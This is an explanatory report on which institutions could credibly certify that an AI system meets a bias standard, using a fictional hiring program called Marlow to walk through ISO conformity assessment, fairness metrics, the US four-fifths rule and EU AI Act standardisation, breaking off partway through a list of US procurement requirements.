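# Who Could Credibly Certify That an AI System Meets a Bias Standard

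## How certification works and what a bias standard would ask

In certification, a body independent of both maker and buyer states in writing that a product, process or organisation meets published requirements. For a kettle or a pacemaker, a committee writes the requirements, an assessor checks the product against them, and an accreditor checks the assessor. Governments rely on this arrangement partly because it spares them from employing engineers to check every product.

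AI systems now sort job applicants, loan requests and hospital patients, and some legislators and companies would like them to be certified for bias, as kettles are for safety. But people who agree on what makes a kettle safe disagree about what makes a hiring program unbiased. Some want it to invite equal shares of men and women to interview. Others want it to be equally accurate for both, and still others think that adjusting a program to account for sex is itself bias.

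### From a committee to a certificate

Suppose a fictional company, Marlow, sells a program that scores job applications from 0 to 100 and passes those above 70 to a human recruiter. Customers worry that the program favours men, so Marlow wants a certificate to show them.

Marlow first needs someone to tell it what "unbiased" requires. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, split the path from law to certificate into five steps and use fairness as an example. A law requires AI systems to be fair. A standard turns that into specific requirements, an assessment procedure fixes how to test each requirement, tools and metrics do the measuring, and a certificate attests to the result. Their complaint is that regulation often stops at the first step: a law may require a fairness assessment without naming a method, a benchmark or a tool. They do point to an Indian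 standard that goes further, TEC 57050:2023, which sets out how to assess and rate the fairness of an AI system and includes a certification process. (It comes from the technical arm of the government department where Agarwal works.)

The standard would normally come from a consensus standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or its European counterpart CEN, whose committees adopt documents by general agreement and vote. A European committee is drafting one on bias, prEN 18283. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), describes the draft as a set of concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias in AI systems. It covers bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, whether it comes from the data or from the design of the algorithm. In February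 2026 the committee was still revising the text and hoped to send it to the European Commission by mid-June, ahead of a public enquiry.

Once a standard exists, ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO, 2020), the vocabulary for conformity assessment, divides the assessor's work into stages. Marlow's assessor would pick a sample of applications, run them through the program under a fixed procedure, review whether the results are good enough to judge by, reach a decision, and issue a statement of conformity. A certificate for version 4 of the program, tested on English-language applications for office jobs, covers only that version and that kind of application. Software companies change their products far more often than kettle makers do, so their certificates can go out of date sooner.

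Accreditors exist because customers like Marlow's cannot easily tell whether an assessor knows any statistics. Accreditation is an accreditor's formal confirmation that an assessor or laboratory is competent and impartial. According to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*, BSI, a British certifier, is accredited by UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditor, and by its Dutch counterpart, RvA, to certify organisations against a particular AI standard. ISO says an accreditor's authority can come from government, public authorities, contracts, market acceptance or the owner of the certification scheme, so an accredited assessor does not necessarily have a state's backing.

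A regulator or a court comes last. ISO says a statement of conformity "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees", and a woman whom Marlow's program turned down could still sue. Legislators can give conformity more weight. In the European Union, the European Commission may ask the standards bodies for a harmonised standard. Once the Commission cites that standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it gets a presumption of conformity with the law. According to the Commission, the burden of proof then shifts to public authorities, who must show that the product does not comply. The same test results could therefore carry much more weight with a European regulator than in an American court.

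### Who counts as a third party

ISO classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing assessed. If Marlow tests its own program, that is a first-party assessment, even if it hires an outside consultant who works on its behalf and under its control. If a bank tests the program before buying it, that is a second-party assessment, because the bank has a user's interest in the result. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Only a third party's statement counts as certification. Marlow's statement about its own program is called a "declaration".

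Two details of these definitions matter for the argument over who should certify AI. The first is that ISO's examples of organisations that represent users' interests include both consumer groups and regulators that enforce product laws to protect the public. On a strict reading, a government agency that tested Marlow's program for the sake of job applicants would be a second party, and its verdict would not be a "certification". I don't think this label should matter much to anyone choosing an institution, because it describes whose interests the assessor represents, not how far to trust its result.

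ISO defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. Payment is not part of the definition, so an assessor that Marlow chose and pays can still qualify as a third party.

### Certifying a company and certifying its product

ISO issues no certificates itself, as ISO's *Conformity assessment* makes plain. It does write rules for those who do, mostly through a joint system with the International Electrotechnical Commission (hence "ISO/IEC"), and accreditors use these rules to judge assessors. Four of them come up repeatedly in debates about AI:

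- ISO/IEC 17025 governs laboratories that carry out testing and calibration.
- ISO/IEC 17065 governs bodies that certify products, processes and services.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs bodies that audit and certify management systems.
- ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific rules to 17021-1, for instance on what auditors must know and how long an audit should take.

A buyer can most easily go wrong by confusing the second and third of these. The best-known AI standard open to certification, ISO/IEC 42001, is a management-system standard. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) defines an AI management system as a set of elements of an organisation that establish policies and objectives, together with processes to achieve them. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* also identifies the management system as what is assessed. Certifiers describe the service in similar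 terms. According to DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, the certificate "demonstrates your commitment" to safe, responsible and ethical AI.

A company can commit to fairness and still get biased results. Suppose Marlow has a written fairness policy, a manager responsible for it, a quarterly test and a log of complaints. Each quarter the test shows that women get through much less often than men, and the manager records the figure, notes that customers have not objected, and schedules another review. An auditor of the management system might criticise this, or might find every required process in place. Either way, the auditor is judging how Marlow runs its affairs, not the program's results. Marlow could therefore hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its program discriminates, without anyone having lied.

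The certificate is still useful. A company that has to look for problems will probably find more of them, and ISO allows a product certifier to draw on an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid testing the same thing twice. But the certificate cannot replace a test of the program or establish compliance with European law. The European Commission considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with the quality management system that the EU's AI Act requires. It has asked for a new standard, which ETUC identifies as EN 18286. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the new standard will be about how a provider runs its organisation.

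### Group disparity and viewpoint slant

People use "bias" for two complaints about AI. Group disparity is a difference in a system's decisions or errors between groups of people. For example, Marlow's program passes 60 per cent of men and 42 per cent of women. Viewpoint slant is when a system's answers tend to favour one side of a political or moral dispute. For example, a chatbot might write a confident essay when asked for the best case for rent control, but a page of caveats when asked for the best case against it.

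Group disparity and viewpoint slant can each occur without the other. Marlow's program doesn't need to discuss rent control, and a chatbot with a strong political lean might serve men and women equally well. The two are also measured in very different ways. To measure group disparity, an assessor counts people and compares the counts, and people disagree about which counts to compare. To measure viewpoint slant, the assessor needs some idea of what a balanced answer would look like, which is often what people disagree about in the first place.

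Work on standards has so far focused mainly on the first kind. According to ETUC's summary, a proposed ISO/IEC specification for healthcare organisations concerns models that are less accurate for certain demographic groups or may unfairly disadvantage them. The summary of prEN 18283 is less specific about groups, but it does not mention political balance.

### Four ways to count

A fairness metric is one way to quantify disparity between groups. Most of the common ones compare two groups on one of four rates.

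The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the program passes. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it passes, and the false negative rate is the share of suitable applicants whom it turns down. Precision is the share of those it passes who are suitable. The two error rates are calculated among applicants grouped by their actual suitability, while precision is calculated among those the program passed.

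Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply through Marlow's program, and that half of each group could do the job well.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Passed by the program | 60 | 42 |
| Passed and suitable | 45 | 35 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 42% |
| False positive rate | 30% (15 of 50) | 14% (7 of 50) |
| False negative rate | 10% (5 of 50) | 30% (15 of 50) |
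| Precision | 75% (45 of 60) | 83% (35 of 42) |

Suitable women here are three times as likely as suitable men to be screened out. Precision is higher for women, likely because they had to clear a higher bar, but a recruiter who looked only at the candidates the program passed on might conclude that it treated women well. A standard that named only one of these rates would catch only some faults, and in some situations no program can equalise all the rates at once.

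The rates also differ in how easy they are to obtain. Marlow can compute selection rates from its own logs if it knows which applicants are men and which are women. The other three rates require knowing who was suitable, and an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done. This is one practical advantage of the selection rate, which American employment regulators used as the basis for their rule.

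### The four-fifths line

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces US employment discrimination law, adopted with other federal agencies in 1978. EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)* sets out the arithmetic in four steps. Work out each group's selection rate; find the highest; divide every other group's rate by it; and see whether any result falls below four-fifths, or 0.80. The result of the division is the impact ratio. For Marlow:

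42/100 ÷ 60/100 = 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

The program falls below the line. Under the text of the Guidelines in EEOC (2024), federal enforcement agencies will generally treat that as evidence of "adverse impact", a substantially different rate of selection that disadvantages a group. The Guidelines then treat the program as discriminatory unless the employer can justify it, usually by validating it. Validation means producing evidence, for example, that the program's scores predict job performance or that its content represents important parts of the work. An employer with good evidence of that kind may keep using the program, but should also look for an equally valid alternative with less impact.

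A ratio of 0.70 therefore prompts an inquiry, but the agencies can also find adverse impact when the ratio is above 0.80. In an EEOC example, an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, which national figures show would exclude 10 per cent of Hispanic applicants and 4 per cent of other white applicants. The selection rates are 90 and 96 per cent, a ratio of about 0.94. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is large and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be excluded. When the numbers are small, a ratio below 0.80 may not be enough to show adverse impact. If an employer picks three of 20 men and one of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, but the agencies would want more information before concluding anything. Marlow could not rely on this exception, because with 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 18 points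 only about one time in a hundred.

The EEOC describes the 0.80 line as a rule of thumb that is "not intended as a legal definition". In court, under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, people can win a case over a practice's unequal effects, known as disparate impact, without proving that the employer meant to discriminate. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, lays out the three steps of such a case, none of which includes the 0.80 figure. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

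In that same opinion, dated 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel calls the Guidelines unconstitutional. It argues that liability for unequal effects, regardless of likely intent, pushes employers to make decisions by race to keep their numbers even. It would let an employer defend a practice by showing only that it rationally serves a valid business purpose, a much easier test than validation. The government's personnel office then removed references to the Guidelines from federal hiring rules, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its own proposed withdrawal to the White House for review. The agency projects that the final rule will be issued in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027, according to the National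 Law Review.

Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out to employers that withdrawal would not remove the underlying liability, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. Opponents of the administration's reading include Burrows (2026), who argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the right question for any screening device, including a machine, is still "does it actually measure what the job requires?" She chaired the EEOC when it began applying the older approach to AI, so she is defending her own policy, much as the Justice Department is defending the current president's. An assessor could correctly certify that the impact ratio for Marlow's program exceeds 0.80, but a customer could not tell from the certificate whether the program is lawful or fair.

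### What a credible certifier would need

The Marlow case suggests four tests for anyone who offers to certify that an AI system meets a bias standard.

A certifier must be able to get suitable data, pick a sample that resembles real applicants, and tell a real gap from noise. It must be independent of the company it assesses, so that Marlow cannot get a better result by threatening to take its business elsewhere. It must also be answerable for its errors. If it passes a program that goes on to reject suitable women, someone must be able to discover the error, and the certifier must lose money, its licence or at least its reputation.

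The remaining test is a mandate for the value choices, meaning a recognised right to make them for other people. Someone has to decide whether to compare selection rates or false negative rates, how large a gap is tolerable, and which groups to compare. A statistician can explain what follows from each choice but has no special standing to make it. Existing rules for certifiers offer little help with this. Judging by the clauses ISO lists, ISO/IEC 42006 covers competence, conflicts of interest, liability, appeals and complaints, which correspond fairly well to the other three tests, but not who may choose among rival ideas of fairness. A kettle certifier has never needed such a clause because it takes the standard as given. Much of the disagreement about bias is over the standard itself, and the mandate has to come from whoever wrote the standard or whoever gave them that job.

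Four positions compete over which institutions could pass these tests:

- Standards committees should write the bias standard, and accredited assessors, including the notified bodies that EU member states designate for checks required by law, should certify against it.
- A public authority should set the standard and check systems itself, because only an institution that answers to voters may make the value choices.
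- Government should set the outcomes it wants and license private verifiers, who would compete to check whether companies achieve them and would lose their licences for bad work.
- Nobody should issue a certificate of fairness at all; outside auditors should have the access to find and publish disparities, and courts should decide which of them are unlawful.

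## The case for standards committees and notified bodies

For about forty years, Europe has relied on standards committees and notified bodies to regulate products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Supporters of this system think it can handle bias in AI too. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already takes this approach.

### The bargain of 1985

Before 1985, European governments tried to write technical details into law. Every government had to agree, and some directives took more than ten years. In May 1985 ministers adopted the New Approach. From then on a law would state only "essential requirements", for example that a toy must not choke a child, and the European standards bodies would write the specifications. A toymaker could still ignore the specifications and prove its toy safe another way. If it followed them, national authorities had to presume that the toy met the law.

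The most obvious reason to treat bias the same way is expertise. A parliament can forbid discrimination, but few of its members could say how many job applications an assessor must test to tell whether an 18-point gap is more than chance, and the answer for a hiring program won't suit a skin-cancer detector. The people who can answer mostly work in companies, universities and laboratories. Since 2021, CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, have brought them together in a joint committee, JTC 21. By July 2026 it had published 18 documents and was working on another 35, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Even Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000 people, has 28 national delegates for AI standards.

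A single European rule may also matter more for bias than for kettles. When CEN adopts a European standard, its national members must publish it as their own and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Without this requirement, Spain might compare selection rates and Denmark false negative rates, and Marlow might find that no version of its hiring program could pass in both countries.

Supporters also answer the question of mandate by arguing that elected legislators have already chosen the values and the committee only turns them into a procedure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, restates in its preamble the duty of providers of high-risk systems to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

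If the committee does the job badly, the European Commission can write "common specifications", a substitute that carries the same presumption of conformity. One ground for doing so is that the standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns", according to the marked-up copy of the amended Act in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission may write them only while no standard on the point is cited in the Official Journal and none seems likely to be within a reasonable time.

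Even so, whoever writes the procedure has much to decide, because the Act doesn't specify a fairness metric or how large a gap is tolerable.

### How the committees try to earn trust

National standards bodies, not companies, vote on European standards. Each votes on behalf of a national committee that can include companies, academics, consumer groups and unions. The standards bodies aim for consensus, which means that no important interest sustains its opposition on a substantial point, even if not everyone agrees. The EU also funds a few organisations, including the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), to represent workers, consumers, small firms and the environment at European level.

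Everyone else can comment during the public enquiry, when the national bodies circulate a draft and vote on it. These bodies already run similar consultations on their own standards. CEN (2025) reported that all of them show drafts to anyone who asks, and that 31 of them (91 per cent) run an online platform for comments. A woman whom Marlow's program turned down is unlikely to use such a platform, but an equality group could use it on her behalf.

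CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) credits JTC 21 with "the widest participation of stakeholders ever engaged in European AI standardization". The comparison proves little, since JTC 21 is the main European committee in the field. The update also cites better evidence, a task group on inclusiveness that has run workshops and surveys and publishes a newsletter for people outside the committee.

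Other EU institutions are not fully satisfied with standard-setting. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to make it faster and give smaller companies more say (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). The following month the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, pressed the Commission over how open the work on AI standards is (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

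International standards rest on a similar claim to legitimacy. In 2000 a committee of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed on six principles for them: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the concerns of developing countries. The principles matter because WTO members have promised to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where they can. A country that writes its own bias test for imported software may have to explain why an ISO test would be inadequate. The AI Act gives international standards a more limited role. People who draft standards under it should take account of international ones that are "consistent with Union values, fundamental rights and interests".

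National accreditation bodies check the assessors. Since 2008, EU law has allowed each member state only one such body, which may not seek profit or compete with the assessors it accredits. Accreditors from other countries periodically evaluate each body through an association called European co-operation for Accreditation, so a body that approved incompetent laboratories would have to justify its decisions to foreign peers.

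Notified bodies also need a member state's designation. DATUREX's *Recital 126*, a consultancy's copy of part of the Act's preamble, lists independence, competence, no conflicts of interest and suitable cybersecurity as the main conditions. The Commission can investigate a notified body whose competence is in doubt and withdraw its designation if the member state does nothing. These layers of oversight did not prevent the breast implant scandal, in which a notified body had approved the manufacturer.

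### From Article 10 to a CE mark

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data that developers use to train and test high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and as far as possible complete and free of errors. Developers must examine the data for harmful biases and take appropriate measures against those they find. They must also take into account the setting where customers will use the system. The Act presumes that Marlow meets this last requirement, even without a standard, if it trains and tests its program on data that reflects that setting.

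For the rest, the Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a formal standardisation request in May 2023. A JTC 21 working group then started drafting prEN 18283, the bias standard, and prEN 18284, a standard on datasets. According to StandICT.eu's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, prEN 18284 defines metrics and methods for qualities such as representativeness and completeness. Marlow would use it to check, for instance, whether the applications in its training data resemble the ones its customers receive.

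Turning legal language into a procedure is hard even for people who write standards. The EU AI Act lets developers process sensitive personal data to look for bias only where this is "strictly necessary" and other data would not be effective. In his slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, James Davenport, who convenes the working group, asks how anyone could standardise such phrases and says help would be welcome.

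EN 18286, the standard for quality management systems, has gone through the later stages, which no bias standard has yet done. Its public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2025), and closed at the end of January. ETUC reported that the draft did not get the required level of approval. The committee still finished the standard by July 2026, well ahead of the January 2027 date on iTeh's page.

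The Commission then has to assess a finished standard before citing it. The draft of EN 18286 helped with this by including an annex that relates its contents to the Act's requirements, listed in the table of contents of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025). According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had cited the standard, the first under the AI Act.

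A citation creates a presumption of conformity only for the requirements that the standard covers. Marlow could follow EN 18286 in full and still gain no presumption about bias in its data. Some older European documents do cover bias, including a technical specification on treating unwanted bias in machine learning. But *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of standards bodies under the Act, points out that these are not standards, so they cannot create the presumption either.

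In the next step, the assessment, Marlow checks that its quality management system meets the Act, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it designed the program the way the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, registers the program in an EU database and adds the CE mark, which for software can be digital. The CE mark is the maker's own statement that the product meets EU law, whether or not a notified body took part, though shoppers often mistake it for an outsider's approval.

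Marlow's duties continue after the sale. It must collect data on how the program performs and report serious incidents, including breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If it substantially modifies the program, it must assess the program again. For systems that keep learning in use, however, the Act does not count changes as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. A program that learns from recruiters' choices could therefore change a good deal, within limits Marlow had set, before anyone had to repeat the assessment.

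### Who does the checking

Under Article 43 of the Act, the system's purpose mainly determines whether an outsider takes part in the assessment. Whether the provider has followed harmonised standards or common specifications matters only in some cases.

| Use of the system | Provider has applied the standards or specifications | Provider has not fully applied them, or none exist |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics: remote identification, categorisation of people, emotion recognition | Provider chooses between its own check and a notified body | Notified body |
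| Critical infrastructure, education, hiring, credit and essential services, policing, migration, justice and elections | Provider's own check | Provider's own check |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | Procedure in the product's own law | Procedure in the product's own law, without any option to skip the outside check by following product standards |

The second row contains most of the uses where people worry about disparities between groups. A company that sells a hiring program or a credit-scoring system checks it without a notified body, no matter how risky the system is or how little of any standard the company has applied. If the bias standard is late, Marlow judges its own program against the general wording of Article 10 and does not have to find an outside assessor.

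Biometrics is the only use on the Act's list of high-risk purposes for which a notified body may be compulsory, and applying standards can remove that obligation. For example, a company selling a face recognition system that makes more mistakes with darker-skinned people may check the system itself once harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements and the company has applied them. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, a notified body is compulsory only for the restricted part. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use the system and the assessment needs a notified body, a public market surveillance authority takes that role.

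Providers cannot currently avoid a notified body in this way, because Article 43 depends on the requirements for the system itself, including those on data, and EN 18286 does not cover them. A biometric provider subject to Article 43 would need a notified body until the Commission cites standards or issues specifications on those requirements. The standards that supporters are waiting for would therefore reduce compulsory outside checking.

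For hospitals, the most important exception is products. When medical device law requires a notified body, that body must also check the device against the Act's requirements on data and bias. If a product law lets a maker skip the outside check by following product standards, the maker can still do so, but only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

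The 2026 amendments replaced only the third paragraph of Article 43, which deals with products, so the rules on biometrics, hiring and credit are unchanged. The new Regulation also lists codes that define what each notified body may assess. Biometrics is the only one of the Act's listed high-risk purposes that has codes, so an assessor could not currently obtain a designation for hiring programs as such.

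The amendments changed who oversees third-party assessment for some large providers. When a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office will in many cases be responsible for any assessment that Article 43 requires. The office will delegate the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the job immediately if it performs badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly.

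### Where the timetable stood in late 2026

Speed was one of the original arguments for the New Approach, but it has been the weakest one for AI. CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By then, EN 18286 was the only requested standard cited in the Official Journal. The others, including the datasets standard, were still in development.

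The bias standard has at least reached the draft stage. *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN, lists a draft of prEN 18283 dated November 2026. National bodies normally put a European draft on sale when its public enquiry opens, so the enquiry has probably begun.

EN 18286, the quality management standard, took just under twelve months to get from the start of its enquiry to the Official Journal. At that pace the bias standard would reach the Official Journal in about November 2027, but it could take longer because bias is a more contentious subject.

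The European Union has given the committee more time by delaying the rules for high-risk systems, which were to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The preamble attributes the delay partly to late standards and partly to late national authorities. If Marlow puts its program on the market before December 2027, it can keep selling it without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. On the twelve-month estimate, the bias standard would arrive a few weeks before Marlow's duties begin.

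The standards bodies have also relaxed their procedures to save time. In October 2025 their technical boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed publication without a final vote if the enquiry vote is positive, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). CEN-CENELEC called the package exceptional and temporary, and stressed that the working groups and the public would still see each draft. But when a draft skips the final vote, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version. Marlow might then gain a presumption of conformity from the first edition before the committee has answered that edition's critics, which would make open comment less useful to them.

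Notified bodies are also behind schedule. The rules for designating them have applied since August 2025, but Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are late in appointing the authorities that designate them. The amending Regulation gives no figure for how many bodies hold an AI designation. The article reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 35 AI Act* requires the Commission to keep an up-to-date public list, and a buyer should check it before relying on anyone's claim to be a notified body for AI.

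Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may temporarily assess the AI in them too, if their existing designation shows that they meet certain conditions in the Act, including some on independence and competence. They must apply for a full AI designation by 28 January 2028. This helps avoid delays to medical AI, but it relies on assessors whose experience is mostly in product safety.

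### Why supporters accept self-assessment

Critics object that none of this amounts to certification for the systems that matter most. They are right under ISO's definitions, which make Marlow's statement about its own program a declaration. Supporters can accept that it isn't certification, because the New Approach never included an outside check for every product. Makers of many toys and electrical goods also declare conformity themselves, and notified bodies concentrate on products where a mistake would do the most harm.

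According to the Act's preamble, legislators limited third-party assessment, at least for an initial period, because existing certifiers know product safety and the risks of a hiring program are of a different kind. This concern about competence is fair, since assessors required to certify every hiring program in 2026 would have had no bias standard to test against and little experience of the subject. Article 43 lets the Commission extend notified-body checks to hiring, credit and the other listed uses without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies.

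Supporters add that a declaration has legal consequences. Marlow has to keep documentation that authorities can demand, and equality bodies can obtain it through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. A company that would ignore a bad review from a consultant might take more care over a declaration that could lead to such a fine.

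How much care a company takes depends on whether anyone is likely to check. People notice a faulty kettle when it burns someone, but a rejected applicant rarely learns how the program treated anyone else. Fines will therefore deter carelessness only if authorities inspect files without waiting for a complaint. Delays in setting up national authorities were one of the reasons the rules were postponed.

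Marlow is free to go further and pay an outside assessor to test its program against the bias standard once it exists. Supporters can fairly say that even voluntary certification needs an agreed text, which the committees are producing. However, the Act lets Marlow process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to look for bias only if no other party gets access to it. Read literally, this would leave a voluntary assessor to rely on Marlow's own totals or collect separate data. The assessor could still recount the men and women, because sex is not on the EU's list of sensitive data.

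## The case for a public authority that sets and checks the standard

Supporters of standards committees argue that legislators choose the values and the committee only writes the procedure. People who want a public authority to set and check the standard reply that a committee writing the procedure also makes much of that choice. The AI Act leaves open, for example, whether Marlow's 18-point gap between men and women is too wide. Whoever sets the tolerable gap decides how many suitable women the program may turn away, and job applicants cannot vote out a standards committee.

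Voters can vote out legislators. When the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI in June 2026, members of parliament passed the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Voters could look up how their own representatives had voted. Public bodies also have watchdogs. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates EU institutions but not private associations such as CEN, so she took her concerns about AI standards to the Commission.

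A public authority can also demand evidence, whereas an assessor that Marlow hires sees only what the contract allows. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, market surveillance authorities can have full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training and testing data, as far as their work requires. They can demand the source code if other evidence is not enough. Legislators can also decide who may see applicants' ethnicity, a question that Marlow and its assessor cannot settle by contract.

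Finally, a public tester has no client to please. In spring 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published test results that put its V4 Pro model level with American models about two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing institute, chose its tests before it saw any results and found the model closer to an American one about eight months old (CAISI, 2026). Those tests measured ability, not bias, but a company could just as easily choose bias tests that make its model look good.

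### Common specifications

*Article 41* of the AI Act lets the European Commission write common specifications in place of a standard. To do so, the Commission tells a committee of member states that the conditions are met, consults the Act's advisory forum, and puts its draft to a vote of national representatives. A provider that prefers its own method must show that the method is at least equivalent to the specifications.

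Late standards are one of the permitted grounds, and CEN and CENELEC missed their deadlines in 2025, so the Commission could probably use that ground for bias today. But it would also have to show that no suitable standard is likely soon, which is harder now that a draft of prEN 18283 exists.

Article 41 also gives the committee's text priority over the Commission's. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard, it must repeal any specification of its own on the same requirements. If a standard it has already cited neglects fundamental rights, the Commission must withdraw the citation before it can write a specification for that reason. Someone who believes that only public bodies may define unacceptable bias would want the opposite order, with the committee filling gaps in a public text.

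The Commission may be moving in that direction. In *Common Specifications*, Sweden's National Board of Trade counts ten sectoral laws that already provide for common specifications and considers the Commission more inclined to use them than before. A text from the Council of the EU (2026) would amend the rules on them in six product laws, covering goods from cableways to batteries. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* includes common specifications among the documents that legislators wanted ready before the postponed AI rules apply.

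Part of the pressure comes from a 2024 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice on public access to harmonised standards. ISO and IEC sell their standards, and according to Kommerskollegium, the Commission has received no harmonised standard based on their work since March 2024. A common specification avoids the dispute over access because the EU publishes its laws for free, so a woman Marlow turned down could read the rule the program had supposedly met.

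### Regulators and testing institutes

Equality bodies are public institutions that help people who have suffered discrimination. If a provider's documents don't show whether an AI system has broken equality law, Article 77 of the Act lets such a body ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. Some equality bodies have already judged algorithms under older laws. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's system for distributing job advertisements discriminated by sex, though the Institute's opinions do not bind companies.

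Sector regulators can contribute knowledge of their fields. A medical regulator can check how often a skin-cancer detector misses tumours in darker-skinned patients, because biopsies eventually show who had one. An employment regulator may have only selection rates to judge by. A single authority for all AI would still need expertise in both fields.

Government testing institutes already have permanent technical staff who can examine a new system quickly. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The assessment covered only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

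But these institutes don't have an inspector's powers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a Chinese model that anyone could download, which staff ran on their own servers. It also tested American models with some safeguards switched off, which presumably required the developers' help. To examine Marlow's private program, such an institute would need Marlow's consent or a new law.

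### What the US government asks of the models it buys

Since July 2025 the United States has had a public bias standard for one kind of AI, the language models that federal agencies buy. President Trump set it in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Agencies may buy only models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires that a model not manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and that developers not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

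Trump's order mainly concerns viewpoint slant. Its chief example of a harmful ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), in which it includes the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism as well as actual discrimination by race or sex. It also cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. The order objects to building the concept of unconscious bias into a model, although some people who work on group disparity would consider unconscious bias a cause of the problem.

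The budget office turned the principles into buying rules in December 2025, in the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also known as M-26-04. Its wording of the neutrality principle omits the order's reference to DEI. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
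- a model, system or data card, which describes matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

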